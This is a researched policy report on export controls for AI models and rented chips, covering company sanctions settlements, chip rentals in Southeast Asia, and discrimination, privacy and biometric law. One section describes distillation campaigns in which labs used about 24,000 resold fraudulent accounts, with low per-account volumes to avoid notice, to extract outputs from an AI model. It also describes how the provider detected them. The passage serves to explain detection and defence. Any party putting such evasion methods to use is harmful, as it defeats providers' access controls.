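The insurer's login system would sign the token with a private key. The vendor and the cloud company would forward it unchanged, and the developer would check the signature with the insurer's public key before comparing the token's contents with its licence. Tying the token to a single request would stop the vendor from reusing it for somebody else. Under a rule like the exemption of 26 June, the token would only have to show that the person works for a listed organisation.

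None of the AI services whose published checks are described above asks for such a token. One obstacle is that a vendor may not want to show its client list to a cloud company that sells a competing tool. The developer also has to know that the key belongs to a real insurer, since a shell company could sign anything. The developer would therefore have to check each employer instead of each employee.

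### What only the employer knows

US employers must check that every new employee may work in the country. The form for this has separate boxes for citizens and permanent residents, but a single box covers both refugees, who are not foreign persons under the EAR, and people on work visas, who are. An employer therefore has most of the information it needs to tell which of its US staff are foreign persons, but not always all of it. It may know much less about contractors, or about a foreign affiliate's staff who use the same software.

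Even a well-informed employer has to match its personnel records to the software its staff use. Greenberg Traurig suggest mapping which users, business units and countries had access to a controlled model, directly or through other tools. A large company might find the model in its programming tools, its sales software and a chatbot on its website. Members of the public use the chatbot, and the employer knows no more about them than the developer does.

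Agents make this harder because they have no citizenship, so the company has to decide which person's status counts. Suppose the insurer's agent takes instructions from three people and sends its results to ten others. If the export is access to the model, the three who instruct it seem to matter most. If the export is the model's output, the ten readers matter too. BIS has not said which interpretation it holds, so a cautious employer would check all thirteen and log who started each task. Checking and logging become difficult when the agent passes work to another company's agent.

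### SAP's unused location data

SAP, a German maker of business software, settled with three US agencies in April 2021 after reporting itself. OFAC (2021), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, counted 190 apparent violations between 2013 and 2018. Most came from sales through resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. The resellers sold to companies that SAP called "pass-through entities", which provided the software to users in Iran.

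Eight of SAP's violations were sales of cloud subscriptions to customers outside Iran who gave access to employees or customers inside it, so accurate customer addresses would not have revealed the problem. According to Kelley Drye's *Over $8 Million in Fines*, 2,360 users in Iran reached SAP's US-based cloud services. Starting in 2011, SAP acquired the cloud businesses that sold these subscriptions. Its checks found that some had no sanctions compliance measures, but it let them operate separately and did not properly fix the problem until September 2017.

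SAP could have found out much of this from the internet addresses of the people downloading its software. Internal audits in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 all found that SAP did not screen these addresses. The first audit recommended tools for verifying users' locations, and the 2010 findings reached the executive board. SAP's US delivery provider had been able to do this screening for years before SAP introduced it in 2015. When SAP reviewed the address data during its own investigation, it confirmed downloads from Iran. A VPN can defeat this kind of check, but many users evidently did not use one.

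A company can be liable for what it knows about end users, so it might think it safer to hold little information about them. OFAC concluded that the address data had given SAP "reason to know" about the Iranian users, even though SAP had not screened that data. Missing data also only partly explains the violations, because some managers knew where the software was going and SAP staff travelled to Iran to secure sales. The resellers advertised their Iranian business on their websites, and whistleblowers had been reporting front companies since 2011.

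BIS's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021) gives its share of the settlement as $3.29 million, plus three compliance audits over three years. SAP also gave up $5.14 million in gains under an agreement with the Justice Department, according to Willkie's *Software company reaches global resolution with DOJ, OFAC and BIS* (2021). OFAC settled for $2,132,174 but treated SAP's larger payments to the other two agencies as covering that amount, so the total was about $8.4 million. OFAC valued the sales in its part of the case at $3.7 million.

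### Microsoft's missing customers

Two years later, Microsoft, which had reported itself, agreed to pay a combined $3.3 million, according to BIS's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023). Of this, $2,980,265.86 went to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which had found 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, on sales and services worth $12.1 million (OFAC, 2023). BIS set its own penalty at $624,013 and took off $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement.

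More than nine in ten of the violations involved the sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. In Russia, Microsoft billed resellers, who billed the final customers. In some bulk sales programmes, the resellers did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about who those customers were, and Microsoft did not get it any other way. Its servers still went on activating and updating software for customers it could not identify.

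In other cases Microsoft had the information and failed to use it. Its screening system did not combine a customer's name, address and tax number when these were in different databases. It missed companies that were owned by blocked persons but were not on the sanctions list themselves. It also missed names in Cyrillic and Chinese, although many customers in Russia and China had entered their details in those scripts. Microsoft sometimes failed to recheck existing customers promptly after the list changed.

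After Microsoft's screening turned away a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a blocked Russian company, employees of Microsoft Russia used a pseudonym to arrange its orders. Better data sharing would not have caught this, because a signed token from that office would have contained the pseudonym. Microsoft later began screening customers from first contact and kept rechecking them. In Russia, where it suspended new sales in 2022, it had also required a detailed review of the final customer before signing service contracts.

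In both settlements, the agencies were concerned with users in sanctioned places and with blocked persons, not with citizenship. Both companies had some data that could have identified these users and blocked persons. An Iranian internet address can show that a user is in a sanctioned place, but a company has no comparable indicator for foreign persons inside the United States.

### Chips rented abroad

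The final user of rented chips has sometimes been openly known, because such rentals were generally legal. Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out this gap in export controls to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*.

The best-documented rental is in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of it. Nvidia sold the Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres then sold 32 server racks with 72 chips each (2,304 in total) to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat installed the racks in Jakarta by October 2025 for a customer Aivres had already found, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up working on AI for finance and health.

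Lawyers considered the deal legal largely because the chips stayed in Jakarta, although PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes them as having made their way to China. None of INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan University, whose representatives reportedly joined the negotiations, was on the Entity List. BIS's May 2025 policy covered only training for military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and INF Tech said it did no military research. On the reported facts, the rental appears to have been lawful at the time, although BIS has since made what Morrison Foerster calls contestable assertions about earlier deployments.

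Under the November 2026 rule, a rental of this size to a company headquartered in Shanghai needs a licence. INF Tech's founder is a Chinese-born American citizen, so a check of the founder's passport would have given no reason to stop the rental.

Aivres does not publish its ownership, and accounts of it differ. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company that the US blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, instead calls Aivres a renamed Inspur subsidiary. The difference could matter because the suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies starts at 50% ownership.

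Fortune (2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, trained models in local data centres and planned to take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the report. A location check would have correctly placed these engineers in Malaysia. Renting the chips was not in itself illegal under US rules, but the report alone doesn't show whether the whole arrangement was lawful.

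Nvidia approved Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, as a partner within four days of its founding in 2023, according to a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A four-day-old company has few customers to investigate, so an early approval is of little use unless the supplier checks again later.

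Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the company's statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 whether server purchases involved false declarations. If the inspectors counted the chips and found them all in place, that would be good evidence against smuggling, but it would not show who was using the chips over the network.

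Some companies further up the chain have already become more careful. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) cites an industry insider as saying that Nvidia had told partners such as Dell and Supermicro it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lenders also delayed a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients, citing due diligence. Banks may be effective at finding out who the clients are, since an operator that needs a loan would find it hard to refuse to answer.

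### Networks of false accounts

SAP and Microsoft dealt with resellers they had chosen, but an AI company can also have resellers it doesn't know about. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

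According to Anthropic, the three companies bought access from commercial services that resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed traffic like theirs with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so an investigator looking at one account at a time might see little wrong.

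Anthropic says it connected the accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and technical details attached to requests. It traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched request data to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax while that campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

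Outsiders can't check these attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported export controls. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic's rival OpenAI lent some support the same month, when it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is different from breaking export-control law. BIS had not then required a licence for ordinary use of Claude.

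Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people most often exploited to set up false accounts. It also began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

### What usage data shows

A provider can tell how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and who pays, without reading what the customer sends. Heim and Egan note that cloud companies already collect usage figures for billing, so controls based on volume need not intrude further on privacy. They also note that a provider can cut off access at any point, whereas a chip exporter cannot do so after delivery.

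Volume separates the very largest training runs from nearly everything else. Heim and Egan supported identity checks for customers above 10^26 operations, the initial threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A high-end chip of the kind behind the figure of 760 chips for the November rule can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, which is an assumption, the calculation is:

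```
10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15)   =  2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
                        ≈  2.9 million chip-days
                        ≈  32,000 chips for 90 days
```

Very few customers rent 32,000 chips for three months, so a provider would notice one that did. But 760 chips running for the same 90 days would perform only about 2% as many operations. Even the 2,304 chips in Jakarta would perform less than a fifth as many, assuming each Blackwell chip does two and a half times the work. At this scale, a company training a language model can look much like one running a popular chatbot or simulating the weather.

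The timing of chip use gives some indication of what a customer is running. A training run tends to keep all its chips busy day and night for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' waking hours. But scientific simulations also run around the clock, as does the training of a recommender system, which the November rule exempts. There seem to be no published error rates for telling these uses apart, so a provider should treat a suspicious pattern as a reason to ask the customer questions.

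AI companies look for different signs. Anthropic looked for huge volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a few valuable skills and spread over many accounts that behaved alike. It had to analyse the prompts themselves, not just billing data, to recognise which skills the requests targeted. A legitimate business that grades thousands of essays also sends repetitive requests, although it has less reason to spread them over hundreds of accounts under different names.

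Customers can also split their work between providers so that each sees only a modest amount. Heim and Egan recommended that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. They suggested protecting commercial secrets with private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two cloud companies could discover that the same customer was renting large amounts from both, without seeing each other's remaining customers. The method would miss a company that had signed up under two unconnected names, because the entries would not match.

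## What do discrimination and privacy law allow a company to ask and keep?

US companies may ask employees and customers about their citizenship when an export rule depends on the answer. But they can break discrimination law if they question people the rule does not affect, demand documents they do not need, or use the answer to decide who to hire. In Europe, a US export order does not by itself justify collecting passports.

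### Hiring people and giving them access

The U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020) forbids employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or firing. It protects US citizens, most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum. The EAR refer to the same provision when they define a foreign person. As a result, anyone the ban protects may work with EAR-controlled technology without a licence, so an employer cannot use the EAR to justify turning them away.

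Section 1324b protects a slightly different group from the one the EAR exclude from the definition of "foreign person". A green-card holder who does not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible loses the protection of section 1324b. She still isn't a foreign person under the EAR, because they list permanent residents separately from the people section 1324b protects.

Employers may distinguish by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. According to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), the EAR and ITAR do not require employers to limit jobs to citizens, because they contain no hiring requirements. They restrict what a foreign person may see before the employer has a licence. An employer can hire a French engineer on a work visa and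 keep her away from controlled files until it has the licence.

The engineer herself has less protection, since the ban on citizenship discrimination does not cover people on work visas. She could sue under a different law, section 1981 of title 42, but such claims can fail if the employer's rule concerns permission to work. In *Aldo De Leon Resendiz v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2023), a student lost his internship offer because he lacked permanent work authorisation. The Fourth Circuit rejected his claim because he had not alleged that ExxonMobil intentionally discriminated against non-citizens.

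Employers must also avoid discriminating by national origin, and this protection does cover visa holders. A company that hires Indian engineers on visas but never Chinese ones could face a national-origin claim, even though the EAR treat the two countries differently. It would be safer to choose the best candidate first and then work out whether the company needs a licence to employ that person.

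### General Motors, SpaceX and OpenAI

General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 in civil penalties after the Justice Department found that, until at least September 2021, the company had required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The passport was irrelevant to the export assessment because green-card holders are not foreign persons.

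From at least July 2019 until May 2021, GM had also combined its export assessment with its check of new employees' right to work, so non-citizens had to produce particular documents even though the law let them choose which ones to show. GM agreed to separate the two checks, train its staff and accept monitoring, but did not admit wrongdoing, according to van der Luit-Drummond (2023), in *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias*.

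In August 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and rejected those who did. SpaceX had said in job postings that export-control law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The company also recruited cooks, baristas and dishwashers, who would seldom need to see rocket designs.

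No tribunal decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. A federal court in Texas halted the case while SpaceX challenged the constitutional status of the judges who would hear it. The department then dropped its complaint in February 2025, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* records. It did so "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had a key role in the Trump administration at the time, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* points out. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the department now reads export-control law differently.

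Since 2025, the Justice Department has concentrated on employers that favour foreign workers. In August 2026, OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $3.2 million, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. Investigators found that the companies had discouraged Americans from applying for jobs the companies wanted to fill with visa holders, for example by advertising on late-night radio. HR Dive reports that both companies denied the allegations.

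The OpenAI case also arose under section 1324b, though it did not involve export control. It cost more than eight times as much as GM's settlement, although it concerned fewer than ten positions. An AI company that hires many foreign researchers could face complaints from either side.

### Separating the right to work from the export assessment

US employers use Form I-9 to record that a new employee may work in the country. The Justice Department recommends a separate procedure for export control.

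| | Right to work | Export assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Every new employee | Only people whose jobs involve controlled items |
| Question | May this person work in the United States? | Does the employer need a licence to give this person access? |
| Documents | The employee's choice from an official list | Proof of citizenship or immigration status |
| Copies | With Form I-9, if the employer keeps any | In a separate file |

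An employee may choose to show the same green card for both the I-9 and the export-control check. The employer should explain that the second request is to find out whether it needs an export licence, and should not write export-control notes on the I-9.

The department advises employers to generally use I-9 forms only to check permission to work, not to search for non-citizens. When the June 2026 order arrived, Anthropic could instead have asked everyone who used the two models whether they belonged to any of the groups that are not foreign persons. It would have had no export-control reason to ask employees who never used the models.

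### Can a company refuse a customer who is not a citizen?

For customers, the main federal law is section 1981, a post-Civil War law that gives all persons within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". A subscription to an AI model is a contract, so the French student in Boston could rely on section 1981 if it covers private companies. A customer in Paris probably could not, because he is outside US jurisdiction.

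Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether section 1981 stops private companies from discriminating against non-citizens. In 1987, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided by seven votes to six that it stops only governments from doing so, in a case about a bank that had refused credit to a non-citizen. It repeated this view in 1989. The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in 1994 in *Duane v. Geico*, after an insurer refused to cover a man's home because he was not a US citizen.

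The disagreement came from the law's history. Section 1981 combines an act of 1866, which protected citizens of every race, with an act of 1870, which protected "all persons". The 1870 act was a response to California's laws against Chinese immigrants, so the Fifth Circuit thought it protected non-citizens only from discrimination by governments. The Fourth Circuit relied on the similar wording of the two acts. It thought that because the 1866 act covered private racial discrimination, the 1870 act should also cover private discrimination against non-citizens.

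In 1991, Congress amended section 1981 to protect these rights from "nongovernmental discrimination". In *Anderson v. Conboy*, Judge Winter (1998) concluded for the Second Circuit that the amended section bars private discrimination against noncitizens. A Jamaican citizen had lost an elected union post because he was not American. The union argued that Congress had been thinking only of race in 1991. Winter replied that Congress could easily have written "race discrimination" and had not. His reading fits the text better, so a company would be unwise to rely on the Fifth Circuit's older decisions, even in Texas.

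US citizens may also be able to use the section. Rhodes reports in *9th Circuit* (2024) that the appeals court covering California applied it to hiring discrimination against citizens, which created another disagreement with the Fifth Circuit.

A company can also face a discrimination claim without refusing anyone service. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022) describes a case in which the plaintiffs said a bank let citizens apply online but made non-citizens come to a branch. The court let them pursue claims under section 1981 and California's Unruh Civil Rights Act. An AI company that asked only non-citizens for a selfie or a video call could face a similar claim, unless an export rule gave it a reason to treat them differently.

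The Unruh Act matters to AI companies because it expressly covers citizenship and immigration status, and many of them are based in California. The Act sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation, so a company that unlawfully excluded 10,000 people in the state could be liable for $40 million.

### When the government requires the exclusion

A company that excludes customers because of a federal order has a much better defence. In *Anderson v. Conboy*, the union warned that employers might be punished for refusing to hire people who were in the country illegally. Winter answered that such an employer would be discriminating on the basis of "noncompliance with federal law", not citizenship. An AI company could similarly argue that it refused the French student because it had no licence to serve him. But the comparison is imperfect, since the student has broken no law and the company would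 need the licence only because of his citizenship.

California's Unruh Act offers a more specific defence. It lets a business verify immigration status, and discriminate based on the verified status, where federal law requires it. A company that guessed who was foreign from surnames or language settings might not qualify, because it would not have verified anyone's status.

The most relevant recent case involved Bank of America, which regularly asked customers who were citizens of Iran or other comprehensively sanctioned countries to prove that they did not live there. Mohammad Farshad Abdollah Nia, an Iranian citizen living in the United States, sent in a form that the bank's letters had wrongly described as permanent proof of residency. The bank closed his credit card account in October 2019, and he sued.

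In *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.*, Judge VanDyke (2026) held for the Ninth Circuit that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for many US sanctions, protected the bank. IEEPA protects people from liability for actions taken in good faith to comply with it. Nia argued that this protection covered only actions the sanctions rules required. The court disagreed because Treasury guidance allowed banks to treat citizenship as a risk factor.

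VanDyke noted that the bank had served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016 and considered a handful of complaints too few to show bad faith. *Bank of America is being sued for discriminating against Iranians*, by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC, reports that the bank disclosed restricting or closing the accounts of 15,000 people of Iranian heritage. This figure suggests that the policy affected far more people than complained, though it does not show how many closures were mistakes.

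An AI company cannot assume that the same protection covers export control, because the EAR rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act. It could still argue that the protection applies, since BIS also lists IEEPA among the legal authorities for the part of the EAR that Lutnick cited in his June letter. The company would have a stronger case while an order was in force than if it screened customers by citizenship in case another order came.

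By shutting its models down for everyone in June, Anthropic avoided this problem, since it treated citizens and non-citizens alike.

### Does a US export order justify collecting passports in Europe?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to US companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company needs one of six lawful bases to collect personal data such as a name, a nationality or a passport number. One basis is a legal obligation, but Article 6(3) limits it to obligations under EU or member-state law, so a US export order does not count.

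The company would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. EU data protection authorities took this approach in 2006 to whistleblowing hotlines that US law required of some companies. They doubted that a foreign law could create a legal obligation that justified using the data, but accepted that a company could have a legitimate interest in complying with it. The company must then show that it needs the data and that people's interests and rights do not outweigh its interest. People can also object to the use of their data.

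Asking for nationality under the June 2026 order would have failed the necessity test for most users in Europe. The order covered every destination abroad, so knowing that a user was in Paris was enough to tell that it applied. Nationality would matter more to a Munich firm whose Iranian engineer worked with controlled US technology, because of the deemed re-export rule.

Even where nationality matters, the GDPR allows a company to collect only the data it needs, and a passport copy contains much more than that. Some countries have additional rules. In Germany, a company needs the holder's consent to copy an identity card and must make the copy recognisable as a copy.

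The GDPR requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. The EAR's five-year retention rule is not an obligation under EU law, so a company could not cite it as one to refuse a user's erasure request. The company might be able to keep a short record to defend itself against legal claims, but keeping a full passport scan would be harder to justify.

The GDPR gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, but not to nationality. A passport photograph doesn't automatically get this protection either. But when software turns a face into numbers to confirm someone's identity, those numbers are biometric data under Article 9, and a legitimate interest is no longer enough to justify processing them. The company usually needs explicit consent. The user must be free to refuse, so the company should offer another way to pass the check, such as showing the document to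 a member of staff.

If BIS asked for a list of European users, the company would also have to comply with the GDPR. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, the company must find other grounds in the GDPR for handing over the names. Fines for breaking the regulation's main rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

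The United Kingdom has similar data protection rules and a stricter discrimination law. Its Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, for both employees and customers. The act exempts nationality rules that British law or ministers impose, but a US order would not qualify.

### Face scans in Illinois and Texas

The best-known biometric law in the United States is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company that collects a scan of someone's face must explain in writing why it is collecting the scan and how long it will keep it, and must get a written release. The company must destroy the scan once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

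People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally. Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person no longer multiply the damages. Even so, a company that negligently scanned 100,000 people in the state without a release could owe $100 million.

The Illinois law doesn't cover ordinary photographs, but it may still apply when a company compares a selfie with a passport. In 2022, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a case against Onfido, which had done such a comparison for a user of the online marketplace OfferUp. The court rejected Onfido's argument that the law excludes information taken from photographs, and held that the company's scans of the user's face could be covered.

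Texas also requires notice and consent, and generally requires companies to destroy a scan within a year after its purpose ends. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of facial recognition.

These deadlines are shorter than the EAR's five-year record-keeping period. The company can avoid the conflict by deleting the face scan immediately and keeping only a note that the face matched the document, since the note contains no biometric data.

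### Breaches of stored identity documents

In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that attackers had gained access through a company that handled its customer support. The breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The attackers claimed to have far more, which Discord denied. Many of the IDs came from users who had appealed Discord's decision that they were too young.

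The breach affected only a small fraction of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, most of whom had never sent it an ID. An AI company that checked every user's citizenship and kept the documents could expose millions of them in a single breach. Users would find this harder to fix than a stolen password, because replacing a passport takes weeks and they cannot change their faces.

Tea, an app on which women share information about men they date, had a similar breach in July 2025. The exposed data included about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that people had sent to verify their accounts. Tea said it had originally stored the data to meet law enforcement requirements related to cyberbullying. A company that keeps copies of passports to comply with export controls would be taking the same risk for a similar reason.

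### Asking for less and keeping less

A company can reduce most of these risks by first checking whether an export rule depends on citizenship. If it does, the company could start by asking every affected user in the United States the same question: "Are you a US citizen, a green-card holder, a refugee or a person with asylum?" Those who answer yes do not need to say which group they belong to. The company should ask the others for their countries only if it has a licence or exception that distinguishes between countries.

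If a declaration is not enough, the user should be able to choose from all the documents that prove the answer. GM's mistake was to demand one particular document from people who could have proved the point with another. After the check, the company might keep only this:

```
reason asked      licence requirement for this model
result            not a foreign person
evidence          government document, signature valid
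face match        passed, scan deleted the same day
document copy     deleted after the appeal period
checked           14 June 2027
delete record     five years after last access
```

The evidence line doesn't reveal whether the person showed a US passport or a green card, so a thief would learn little from it. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to send the document to the company.

If investigators later find a batch of forged passports, a company that has deleted its copies of users' documents cannot check which users showed one. It could keep a coded version of each document number, made with a secret key, and compare it with the numbers on the forged passports. This code would still be personal data under the GDPR, and BIS might want more evidence than the short record contains. A company may reasonably keep copies in a secure separate file for a few employees with access to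 model weights, but doing so for millions of subscribers is much harder to justify.

Anyone who fails the check should be able to appeal to a person with the authority to change the result. The GDPR requires this for some automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which might include cutting someone off from a tool they need for work. The notice that someone has failed should name the missing document and the deadline. Otherwise, they may send the same form again or ignore the next request because they assume it is a mistake. The company also has to delete documents from the appeal file, including copies its support contractor holds.

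## Would tracking something other than citizenship work better?

For most customers of AI and cloud companies, how much computing power they rent and who controls them are better guides to the danger than their engineers' citizenship. The case for tracking citizenship is stronger for the few employees who could copy a model's weights, though reviewing each person individually is probably more accurate there too. Each alternative also misses something important.

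| Fact tracked | Does it predict risk? | Can a company verify it? | Who bears the errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizenship | Weakly, and mainly for states that coerce their citizens | With some documents, but badly for a mass online service | Harmless foreigners, and citizens without papers |
| Computing power rented | Well for training large models, badly for using them | Yes, unless the customer splits its work | Large customers with ordinary projects |
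| A name on a restricted list | Well, for those listed | The name, yes; a front company, often not | Mostly the public, when a front company gets through |
| A place on an approved list | As well as officials choose | Easily, through the employer | Everyone whom officials have not considered |
| An employee's contacts and conduct | Probably best of all | Slowly and intrusively | Staff with families abroad |
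| A chip's location | Well for smuggling, not for remote use | Yes, to within a few hundred kilometres | Data centre owners |

### The case for nationality rules

One advantage of nationality rules is that US law already has one, the deemed export rule, which chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have followed for decades. The rule treats citizenship as a kind of destination, because a French engineer who learns how to make a controlled chip may one day take that knowledge to France. It is also fairly easy to apply to staff, since an employer can check a document instead of judging someone's loyalty.

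A second argument is that a state can pressure its citizens. In January 2026, eleven senators urged Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese citizens from working in the national laboratories, according to *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). They argued that vetting is not enough because Chinese law forces citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing also threatens people abroad. A speaker at a US Senate hearing likewise said that China legally compels its citizens to disclose information that could serve its strategic goals. If this is right, even an honest researcher who passes every check is still a risk, because officials in China could later threaten her parents.

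The argument that governments can coerce their citizens abroad is serious, but it does not fit the EAR's categories very well. A Chinese citizen with a green card is not a foreign person under the EAR, although her parents are just as exposed to pressure as those of a colleague on a work visa. Someone who moved from China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. But the June 2026 order covered Swedes and Canadians, whose governments nobody had accused of coercing them. A rule designed around coercion would be based on family, property and travel, much like individual vetting.

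A legal duty to help the state also shows only that officials can ask for help, not how often they ask or how many people comply. If a laboratory employs 500 Chinese citizens and one of them would pass on secrets, excluding all 500 stops that person but also shuts out 499 people who would not. That might be justified for model weights, because nobody can get them back once they have leaked, but it is much harder to justify for a chatbot that helps people with spreadsheets.

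Restricting access by citizenship also harms the laboratory. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China actively recruits such researchers, so a rule that denies them access to American models could lead some to join Chinese laboratories.

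### R Street's objection

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thinks that export controls cannot work for AI services because such controls need physical chokepoints. An inspector can check a machine's serial number, assess the building where the owner stores it and return later to see whether it is still there. A company that offers a model in the cloud has only a registration form that doesn't ask about nationality and an IP address that a VPN can disguise. An American can also put a question to the model and forward the answer to a foreigner.

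A perfect citizenship check at login would not stop a user from emailing the AI's answer to someone abroad. If the answer contained controlled technology, sending it could still require a licence, but the AI company would not see the email.

The claim about physical chokepoints goes too far, though. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide on the evening the letter arrived, which no exporter could have done with a shipment of chips. Anthropic did lack information about its users, but a company can collect more if it has time and accepts the cost. Export-control law has also long covered technology and source code, which people can email.

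R Street calls compliance "completely impossible", which was true for the general public that evening. It also says Anthropic could not use location controls to exclude a foreign-born engineer in its own San Francisco office. Birthplace is not the test, and Anthropic did not need to locate its engineers because an employer has immigration papers for its staff. Amazon's GovCloud has shown that a service can be limited to US persons if each customer vouches for its own people.

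R Street is right that ITAR does not cover a general-purpose chatbot, but this proves little because Lutnick based his letter on the EAR. It is also right that the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks identify their customers, does not apply to AI companies. But other laws can still impose similar checks, and the November 2026 rule already requires data centres to do due diligence.

R Street is more convincing about foreign policy. It argues that the order showed other countries that the American government could cut off any model at any time without having to say why, and so gave them a reason to build their own. This damage came from the order's breadth and suddenness as much as from its nationality test. A business in Paris would have drawn the same conclusion from an order based only on location.

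### Checks on the largest users only

In 2023, Heim and Egan proposed know-your-customer checks only for customers using more than 10^26 operations, a threshold they wanted the Commerce Department to keep adjusting. Providers would verify these customers' identities, watch for fraud and refuse organisations on the Entity List. They would use billing data to identify which customers to check, so they would not have to question everyone else.

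Heim and Egan did not propose banning whole countries. They reasoned that the government could wait for evidence of a serious danger and then tighten the rules quickly, because a provider can end a rental at any time. They expected American officials to get that evidence first, partly because President Biden's 2023 order required US developers to report the results of safety tests. President Trump has since revoked the order, which makes waiting riskier.

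Welch and Fist (2024) argue in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that a customer using 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips on a fast network probably isn't running an ordinary website. But developers keep getting the same ability from less computing, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed computing threshold. If the amount needed halved every year (an assumption), a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 would take an eighth of that in late 2026, or about 4,000 high-end chips for 90 days instead of 32,000.

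The threshold does not cover people who use a finished model. Someone who wants to use Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a power company's software does not need to rent chips, and may need fewer requests than an ordinary programmer makes in a morning. A check on the largest users would therefore not have addressed the concern behind the June order.

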